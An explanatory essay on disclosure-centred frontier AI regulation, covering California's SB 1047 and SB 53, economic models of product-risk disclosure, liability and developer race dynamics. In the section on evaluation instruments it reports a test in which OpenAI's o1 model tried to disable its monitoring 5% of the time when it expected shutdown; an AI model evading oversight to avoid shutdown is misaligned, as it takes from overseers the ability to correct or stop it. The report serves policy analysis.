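# Disclosure-centred AI regulation and the risks it cannot reach

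## How disclosure rules are meant to make AI safer

Disclosure-centred regulation mainly requires companies to produce, publish or report information, without setting how safe their products must be. Much of the new law on advanced artificial intelligence is of this kind. It applies chiefly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's statute defines them as those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must typically test its models, publish the results and its safety plans, and report serious incidents to an authority. Whether to release a risky model remains mostly the company's decision. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026),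 the question for policymakers is whether such regulation deals adequately with catastrophic risk. The answer depends on whether, and how, disclosing information makes AI safer.

A rule that requires a developer to publish the result of a safety test still allows it to release a model that fails, even on the same day. A rule against releasing models that fail the test would prevent this. California's legislature passed a bill of each type within about a year.

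Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon (archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). This was a general standard, similar to the one in negligence law, and the bill set no passing score for tests. Developers would have designed their own testing procedures, subject to a yearly outside audit.

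Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has no such ban. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law specifies no standards or methods for the plan, but a company that has written one must follow it. SB 53 therefore turns a company's promises into legal duties, but does not set how much the company must promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could lawfully announce that it does next to nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant.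 A company can also drop a promise by publishing a revised plan with a justification.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. Amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 would have required them only to disclose whether they had kept that ability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which drafted the amendments, called this "a disclosure requirement only". A developer that could not shut its model down promptly could have complied by saying so. The enacted list of what a plan must cover does not include even this disclosure.

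California's official documents differ on how much safety to expect from transparency. In its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The legislature's findings in the statute are more modest, stating an intent to create more transparency and then adding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

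### The instruments

Most disclosure starts with an *evaluation*, a test by the developer or an outsider of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers usually report the results in a *model card* or *system card*, a document published with the model that describes its abilities, limits and safety test results. OpenAI's card for its o1 model, for example, recorded a test in which the model had reason to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, cites this result.

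A *safety framework* is a developer's own written plan for finding and managing severe risks, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. For example, a company might commit to tighter security once a model can give expert help in virology. An *incident report* is a notice to an authority that a defined safety event has happened. Aviation and vaccine regulators have long collected such reports, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend them for AI, arguing that even perfectly designed precautions will not prevent every harm.

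A *whistleblower channel* gives employees a protected way to report what their employer has withheld. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing protections often cover only breaches of law. A company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not break any law. SB 53 narrows this gap by making the published framework binding and protecting designated safety staff who report violations.

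Governments also have tools that affect conduct directly. A *performance standard* sets a level of safety that a product must reach, whatever its maker discloses. California's building code, for example, caps the height of a step at 7.5 inches. *Licensing* requires permission before going ahead, as when regulators review toxicity studies before they register a pesticide. In an *audit*, an outsider examines whether a company has done what it promised or what the law demands. Audits are one form of *verification*, in which someone other than the developer checks that a disclosure is true and complete. *Liability* makes a company pay after harm has occurred, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand.

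Laws mix these measures freely. SB 1047 combined its release standard with published safety protocols, incident reports, audits, a new state board and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for repeat offences. SB 53 kept the publication requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

### From a published fact to a safer model

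For published information to make a model safer, four things have to happen:

1. The developer discloses the facts that bear on the risk.
2. Those facts are true.
3. Someone able to act on them does so, whether a regulator, a customer, an investor or a legislator.
4. That reaction changes what pays for the developer, so that the safer course becomes the cheaper one.

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A disclosure rule could still fail to reduce the danger in several ways. The law might accept a summary that omits those tests, the developer might describe the results misleadingly, or nobody with influence might read the summary. Customers might also read it and keep buying because the victims of an attack would be strangers to them, so releasing the model would still be profitable. Harm to people who are neither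 the developer nor its customers is called external harm. Catastrophic risk consists largely of external harm, so customers' self-interest is a weak safeguard against it.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps where chains like this one break. It covers only the disclosure of training data, under laws such as California's AB 2013 and parts of the EU AI Act. Its framework applies to safety disclosure more readily than its specific findings do.

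The *specification gap* arises when a rule requires developers to disclose the wrong facts for its purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data include copyrighted material, but an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book needs a way to search the data for it, which no current policy provides. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires developers to disclose the results of risk assessments but doesn't define an adequate assessment, so a developer can truthfully report the results of an easy one.

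The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires developers to disclose and what they accurately disclose, if they disclose anything. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to run through California's unfair-competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Disclosing the use of copyrighted data can invite a far more expensive lawsuit, so a developer may rationally prefer silence. A frank safety assessment could be similarly costly if it later surfaced in a lawsuit over harm. Outsiders also cannot easily catch a false statement, because they can learn little about the training data from the finished model. Shen and colleagues find much the same problem with American nutrition labels, the usual model for AI disclosure.

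The *impact gap* is the gap between accurate disclosure and changed behaviour. It covers both how readers use the information and what incentives developers face. For disclosure to change behaviour, readers must understand it and have alternatives, which they lack if every capable model was trained on much the same internet data. Their pressure must also lead developers to improve their practices, though a company might find it cheaper to improve its paperwork. Shen and colleagues therefore propose that disclosures serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else. They argue mainly from statutes, technical limits and earlier research on disclosure, so the gaps they describe are best read as places where safety disclosure might fail, not as proof that it has.

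### Discipline now, or evidence for later

Defenders of disclosure have two different reasons for expecting it to help. One is that exposure disciplines firms. They expect investors and customers to desert a company that publishes alarming results, shareholders and the public to press for reform, and concern for reputation to secure compliance even where enforcement is light. Bommasani and colleagues add that where safety practices are public and verified, companies that lag stand out, which gives companies reason to engage in a "race to the top". Their argument depends on verification, because without it competition could just as easily reward the company with the most reassuring disclosures. The argument that exposure disciplines firms holds only if all four steps work before the developer makes its decision.

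Disclosure is also meant to gather evidence for later rules, so a safety report can be worth having even if it changes nothing at the company that wrote it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His objection reflects what policy writers call the evidence dilemma, in which a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for future policy. Bommasani and colleagues want to prevent AI companies from knowing more about the harm their products do than they tell the public, as tobacco and energy companies once did.

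Safety then depends on the later rule. For that to work, the reports must be frank and comparable enough to learn from, and a legislature must act on them before the harm occurs. Americans for Responsible Innovation raises the problem of timing. If a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a system already in use, SB 53 gives no authority emergency powers and imposes no general duty to reduce the risk, though the company's own framework may. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, but this does not show that legislatures are learning from the reports.

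The slogan "trust but verify" combines both rationales. Developers know their models best, so a regulator should begin with their accounts. But developers have commercial reasons to slant those accounts, and they do not fully understand the technology themselves. Outside evaluators add more people, varied expertise and independence. Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as a means to other goals, and often not enough to achieve them. In response to the charge of "transparency washing", that disclosure is a futile substitute for real change, they propose making the information public and planning in advance how to analyse it and base decisions on it.

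Commentators disagree on whether SB 53 follows this prescription. Ziosi and co-authors write that the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation find no systematic way to do this in the law, and expect enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The drafting history supports the critics. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

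The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Nearly everyone in both agrees that disclosures need checking, but they disagree about the worth of a law that provides for little checking. The camps also overlap, since Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, co-wrote the critique by Shen and colleagues. Singer, the California report's other lead writer, was also a lead writer of the Carnegie report, so the two reports' endorsements are hardly independent.

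Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit*, a commentary of January 2026, makes the more basic objection that SB 53 has companies describe what they are doing without proving that it works. The commentary gives the law an average score of 1.75 out of 5 on governance, safety, accountability and data stewardship, but the scores rate the statute's wording against a checklist, not how developers behave. It also wrongly claims that no model yet met the law's computing threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that outside analysts had counted a few by October 2025. Its description of SB 1047 as having "defined safety tests" is imprecise. Its historical examples are also weaker than they seem. Financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, but things might have been worse without it.

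The central objection holds despite these faults. The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to supply the proof. Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and a fixed pass mark on an unreliable test could reassure people more than it protects them. This is a strong argument against a numerical standard, but a weaker one against SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable risk", which required a defensible judgement and did not depend on any single score.

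### The regimes in outline

Lawmakers have mostly chosen lighter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks by the think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception. According to CSIS, its law requires third-party evaluation, which legislators removed from both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before the final texts. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

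| Regime | Main demand | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models evaluate them, reduce risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Enacted June 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks and report critical incidents | In force 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |
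| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus compulsory third-party evaluation | Passed by June 2026 |
| US executive action | Companies may give the government access to models before release, under a voluntary framework | Order of June 2026 |
| Voluntary pledges (Seoul commitments) | Leading AI companies promise to publish safety frameworks and manage severe risks | May 2024 |

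## Economic models of when disclosure changes a firm's behaviour

The best-known economic result on disclosure, called unravelling, long predates AI regulation. It is that sellers will reveal bad facts about their products even without a law, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Most later work examines when this result fails.

### Unravelling

Suppose five developers sell AI models that differ only in risk. A harmless model would be worth $100 to a buyer, but these five would cause a buyer expected harm of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 respectively. Each developer knows its own figure. Buyers know the five figures but not which developer each belongs to.

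While every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average harm of $30 and pay $70 for any of the models. The safest developer can publish its harm figure and charge $90. The developers still silent are then more dangerous on average, so buyers pay them less, and the safest of them has a reason to publish too.

| Harm figures still unpublished | Average harm | Price while silent | Next to publish, and its new price |
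|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 | $30 | $70 | The $10 developer, $90 |
| $20, $30, $40, $50 | $35 | $65 | The $20 developer, $80 |
| $30, $40, $50 | $40 | $60 | The $30 developer, $70 |
| $40, $50 | $45 | $55 | The $40 developer, $60 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | None |

The last developer can stay silent, but it gains nothing, because buyers know what its silence means.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this works even with a single seller. In his example, a seller of boxed apples may be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a customer, and called the customer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

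Grossman concluded that a law against lying is enough where disclosure costs nothing, but he urged "extreme caution" in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly. He also thought a broad duty to disclose could do harm, since sellers afraid of lawsuits would bury the important facts among irrelevant ones.

Both authors take the quality of the product as given, so unravelling explains who discloses but not whether products become safer. Safety improves only if developers then respond to prices. Once prices reflect risk, the most dangerous developer can charge $10 more if it cuts its harm from $50 to $40, and it will do so if the improvement costs less than $10 per buyer. Defenders of disclosure hope for this incentive, which in these models is only as strong as buyers' willingness to pay for safety.

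### Where unravelling stops

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, lists eight assumptions behind the result. Three are that disclosure is free, that sellers know everything about their own quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. AI developers and their customers fit these assumptions poorly.

Disclosure usually costs something, and Jovanovic (1982) studied this case in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*. Suppose a credible audit costs each of the five developers $12 per buyer. The two safest still publish, and keep $78 and $68 after paying for the audit. The third would keep $58 if it published, but can get $60 by staying silent with the two most dangerous, so all three stay silent. The most dangerous developer now sells at $60 instead of $50. Jovanovic nevertheless found no case for compulsory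 disclosure, and concluded that firms disclose more than is good for society. He warned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that firms cannot misrepresent the facts.

Buyers may also be unsure whether the firm has any facts to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who does not know. Take six developers, each equally likely to have a model that causes $10 of harm or one that causes $50. Four have tested their models. Two of these found $10 and published it, while the other two found $50 and kept quiet. Buyers cannot tell these two from the two that never tested, whose expected harm is $30. The four silent developers average $40 of harm, so buyers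 who would pay $100 for a harmless model pay them $60. A developer that knows its model causes $50 of harm therefore earns $10 more per buyer than it would by admitting it.

In Milgrom's model, verification means that the customer can check each reported fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few outsiders could check that statement from an AI developer. Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few facts. If a developer had fifty test results and its customers could absorb five, it would show them the best five. The customers would correctly assume that the other results were no better than the worst one shown, but they would not learn how bad those results were.

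Buyers must also know that a hazard may exist. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a firm is less likely to disclose a hazard when more of its customers have never thought of it. Even people who know that a seller may be hiding something can be too trusting, as in a laboratory experiment described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*.

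Bad news about one product sometimes hurts the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even if some brands were less harmful than others. A frank account of dangers common to all frontier models could similarly reduce demand across the industry. A warning can also reveal a developer's progress to its rivals, a problem that Ding (2026) models in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

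These failures are the economic case for compulsory disclosure. If the law forced the two developers that found $50 of harm to publish their findings, they would lose their extra $10. But a duty to disclose covers only what a developer knows, and it affects how much the developer wants to find out.

### The incentive not to test

In the example of the six developers, testing pays while developers can legally withhold the results. A developer that tests has an even chance of selling at $90, with a good result, or at $60, by hiding a bad one. Its average price is $75, compared with $60 for a developer that does not test, so the test is worth $15 per buyer before its cost.

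Under a duty to disclose, the same test leads to a price of either $90 or $50, which averages $70. A developer that has not tested also gets $70, because buyers know it is hiding nothing and expect the average harm of $30. Testing now brings in no extra money, so a developer that has to pay for it will not test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, a firm still gains from testing under compulsory disclosure, because it can adjust its price to the result, but it always gains less than when it may hide the result. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers the unfavourable results that firms already have, but firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, so buyers then receive more favourable results. Either policy can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple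 way to tell which.

Less testing can sometimes be harmless. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may hide bad news investigate too much, since they profit from good results and ignore the rest. On that view, compulsory disclosure cuts only wasteful testing. The two conclusions seem to differ because Polinsky and Shavell's firms generally collect only part of a test's value, and exactly half when demand is linear, so they test too little under compulsory disclosure. An AI developer probably collects even less of the value of testing whether its model helps with biological weapons, because most of the people the test might protect will never buy the model. Too little testing therefore looks like the bigger danger for AI. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, add that compulsory disclosure no longer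 gives sellers ideal incentives if they know more than buyers before they investigate, as AI developers surely do.

The incentive not to test has limits, though. Developers need many tests just to build a product that works. Polinsky and Shavell also note that if firms have some idea of their own risks, buyers will take a refusal to test as a bad sign. A developer that refused to run a well-known safety test might therefore lose sales. The incentive not to test should be strongest for obscure tests that are useful mainly for finding dangers.

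A duty to test would remove the advantage of ignorance, because all six developers would have to find out how dangerous their models were. A duty to disclose would then give buyers the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt it could, because regulators know too little. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the cables last. An AI developer could likewise satisfy a vague duty with an easy test, the weakness already noted in SB 53.

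Outside testing, which Bommasani and colleagues call essential, is a partial answer because an evaluator with access to the model can look for dangers that the developer would rather not find. But a duty to test does not oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

### When strangers bear the harm

The analysis so far assumes that customers bear the harm. Suppose instead that a safeguard costs $10 million and would cut the expected harm from a model by $100 million, of which customers bear only 5%. Disclosure works perfectly, so everyone knows these figures. Customers will pay at most $5 million extra for the safer model, because that is all the harm it spares them. The developer would lose at least $5 million on the safeguard, so it skips it, and society misses a net gain of $90 million. More disclosure cannot help, because everyone is already fully informed.

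The developer invests only if prices, damages or fines make it bear enough of the harm. If *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *H* the harm it prevents and *s* the share of that harm that the developer bears, it invests when *s* × *H* ≥ *c*. In this example, *s* must be at least 10%, or $10 million. Customers account for at most half of that through the price, so liability or fines would have to account for the other $5 million. The developer would therefore need to expect to pay for a little over 5% of the $95 million in harm to strangers.

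Disclosure can be enough when safeguards are cheap. If this safeguard cost $4 million, informed customers would pay for it, while uninformed customers might not. The figures are invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. It adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

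Liability can close the gap in two ways. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Polinsky and Shavell consider only harm to customers, and find that strict liability makes disclosure rules irrelevant because customers expect full compensation and the price already reflects the risk. Under negligence, firms avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so customers bear the remaining risk and have a reason to want information about it.

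The same reasoning extends to strangers. Strict liability would make the developer responsible for the full $100 million, so it would spend $10 million to avoid that liability. Negligence could have the same effect, but only if a court could learn that the safeguard existed, roughly what it would have cost and roughly how much harm it would have prevented. Disclosure can supply that evidence, so disclosure and liability work better together. Grossman observed that a seller who cannot prove its quality in advance can offer a warranty instead. Liability in effect gives a warranty to strangers, who have no chance to ask for one.

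Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose the $100 million represents a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. A developer with $40 billion in assets can lose only that much, so liability gives it a reason to spend at most $4 million on prevention. Even with the customers' $5 million, that does not cover the safeguard. Small fines have a similar problem. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below the missing $5 million, and it applies to breaches of the statute rather than to harm.

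Liability can also make firms less candid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, warns that firms may suppress an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and reports signs of this in cyber insurance. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for what they report. This protection should cover the reporting but leave the developer liable for the harm. Otherwise, it would remove the incentive that liability was meant to create.

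Penalties for nondisclosure can also backfire. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of being caught makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to the state would not have that effect.

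### Investors, insurers, employees and courts

Defenders of disclosure can reply that customers are not the only audience. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that published facts support a system of auditors, banks, journalists and courts that keeps most firms honest. In the example, these groups would only have to add $5 million to the developer's cost of skipping the safeguard, even if they did not care about all $100 million of harm. They could do so through more expensive capital, higher insurance premiums, staff departures or lawsuits.

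Investors would need to know how much a safety failure could cost the company. Strauss and O'Reilly want American securities regulators to define which AI incidents a company must report, including major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails. They also want to close the loopholes that let large AI companies raise huge sums while remaining private. Under their test, an incident matters if an investor would care about its effect on the firm's operations, customers and earnings. Harm to third parties passes that test only if it is likely to affect the company's business, for example through a lawsuit, a new regulation or a boycott.

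An insurer would need to know how likely a loss is, how large it could be and who would legally have to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore favours disclosure mandates and clearer liability rules. It also proposes a government incident database to which companies could report anonymously. But a developer that is not liable for a harm has little reason to insure against it, so it will not face higher premiums when the risk increases.

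Some employees may resign or protest over a danger to strangers even if the company would not be liable for it. They would need to know what the company has promised, what its tests found and whether managers acted on the results. Publication helps most with the promises, since staff may know the rest before the public does. Their influence also depends on how hard they are to replace.

Courts need the most detail. A claimant has to show what the developer knew, what precaution it could have taken and that its model caused the harm. A published risk assessment may help with the first two, but it helps much less with proving causation, especially if the attacker used several models or the harm appeared years later.

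Investors and insurers therefore respond to harm to strangers mainly when something else, usually the law, makes the company pay for it. Their reactions can strengthen liability but are a poor substitute for it.

### How far the theory goes

Small changes in assumptions can reverse some of these results. Daughety and Reinganum (2008) argued that the older finding of excessive disclosure depended on assuming that each customer buys a single unit. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient or Excessive*, reworked their example and still found excessive disclosure. He found too little disclosure when the worst products are not worth buying at any price, and also when buyers expect low quality from the start. Models of AI regulation disagree in the same way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes an earlier model in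 which weak safety rules backfire, but finds no such effect after adding competition and bargaining among the firms that build on an AI model.

Theory is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular disclosure law will do more good than harm, but it is better at showing what a law must do to work. The external-harm calculation relies on the fewest assumptions: disclosure alone will not make a developer that cares only about profit buy a safeguard that costs more than the developer can recover or save by using it. Only evidence about how firms behave can show how many real safeguards are in that position, and whether investors, employees and others add enough pressure to change the outcome.

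## Models of races between developers, and what information does to them

A developer that tests for an extra month pays more in wages and computing, and may also lose the market to a competitor that releases first. Economists and political scientists have modelled races of this kind, and in several of their models they examine whether developers take more or less care when they can see how much progress their rivals have made.

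### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

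A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Talent and resources mostly decide the race when *µ* is large, but taking fewer safety precautions can decide it when *µ* is small.

In an example with two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. In the first case, neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both then choose complete safety, and each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55% of races, but its AI would work in only 90% of those, or just over 49% of all races. This is less than the 50% it gets with complete safety, so neither team makes the cut and there is no risk of disaster. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance fairly realistic, because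 research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams have less need to. Averaged over all pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is one in three.

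If both capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would make its score equal to its capability. To be sure of winning, the leader must therefore keep its safety level no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, for example, must stay at or below 0.3. The average chance of disaster rises to five in twelve, or 42%.

Public information is most dangerous in a close race. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. With public information, its lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5, public information would help, because the leader would know it could be completely safe and still win. With these values of *e* and *µ*,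 public information makes half of all races safer and half more dangerous. The average harm is larger than the average benefit because safety cannot rise above 1, however large the lead.

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* presents this as a general rule that more information means more danger. The formulas support something narrower:

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
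|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second race, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, public information is safer than private. In the third, the choice between them makes almost no difference, because the five competitors have already given up most of their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the effect of enmity, and add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

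### Adding luck

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal of risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model, which has the same structure but concerns states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. A number, *m*, sets how decisive a small advantage is. If one of two evenly matched states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20.

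In the main simulation, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that, because close rivals respond quickly to a change in *m*. When cutting corners stops bringing much advantage, two states that know they are level soon restore their precautions. States that do not know each other's position adjust more slowly, because a weak state still fears that it is far behind.

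Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low values of *m* with new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high values with the last stages of a race or with improvements to an existing technology. They warned against believing hype about rapid AI progress and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but that reassurance is much less convincing today. Frontier developers now mostly improve systems that already work, which suggests a fairly decisive race and weakens the case for publishing capabilities, although nobody has measured *m* for AI.

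The article's historical cases suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, proved that a rival was close and pushed President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the article uses one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how carefully it builds them.

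They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state benefits less from its own care and so takes less care. This version fits AI better, because a developer that comes second usually releases its model anyway.

### A two-developer example

A simpler game shows what publication can and cannot change. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

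| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each earn 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. If a law now makes both publish their test results, but publication changes none of the payoffs, each developer knows more about the danger and still does better by rushing.

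A penalty for rushing can change the outcome. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that rushes alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If its rival also rushes, it gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by being careful. Any penalty above 1 makes care the better choice in both cases. Disclosure can help because an authority can punish only the rushing it discovers. If it discovers one case in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

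Economists call the game without a penalty a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this model of the race to people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, and disputes it, arguing that racing is also dangerous for the racer. Suppose this danger cuts the lone rusher's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A developer then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or rushes. Information matters much more in this game, because proof that a rival is being careful is a reason to be careful too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

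*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second can make players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is largely about how bad losing is. A developer that regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster has little reason to slow down, as in the race with enmity at 1.

### How visible restraint can last

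The strongest case for disclosure comes from models in which two developers interact repeatedly. Each can promise to be careful as long as the other is, and to rush permanently if the other rushes. This promise works only if each developer can see what the other does.

With the original payoffs, and each round worth 90% as much as the one before, being careful forever is worth 30 to each developer. A developer that rushes and is found out after one round gets 4, then 2 in every later round, for a total of 22. If it can hide its rushing for six rounds, the total is 29.4, slightly less than it would get by being careful. If it can hide it for seven, the total is 30.4, slightly more. Verified disclosure can therefore sustain restraint without any fine, by shortening the time a developer can rush unseen.

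In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and a permanent race is no longer stable. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last. In one example, both firms would gain if they slowed down together, but neither gains by slowing down alone. A leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races too.

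Secrecy matters most at these intermediate levels. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, and safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed. A firm that secretly races for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety research gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. If the delay is long enough, firms do better by cheating and stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten this delay. But transparency cannot make firms hold back when the risk to them is low, and they do not weigh harm to strangers unless they have to pay for it.

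When trust is low, a modest increase in the speed of information can also be worse than none. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop for good but fear that a rival never will. Take the average time before a continuing race brings disaster as one unit, and suppose that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the paper's example values, the firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes three units to arrive, because waiting to learn whether the rival has stopped is too dangerous. If news takes one unit, each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, so both keep racing. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

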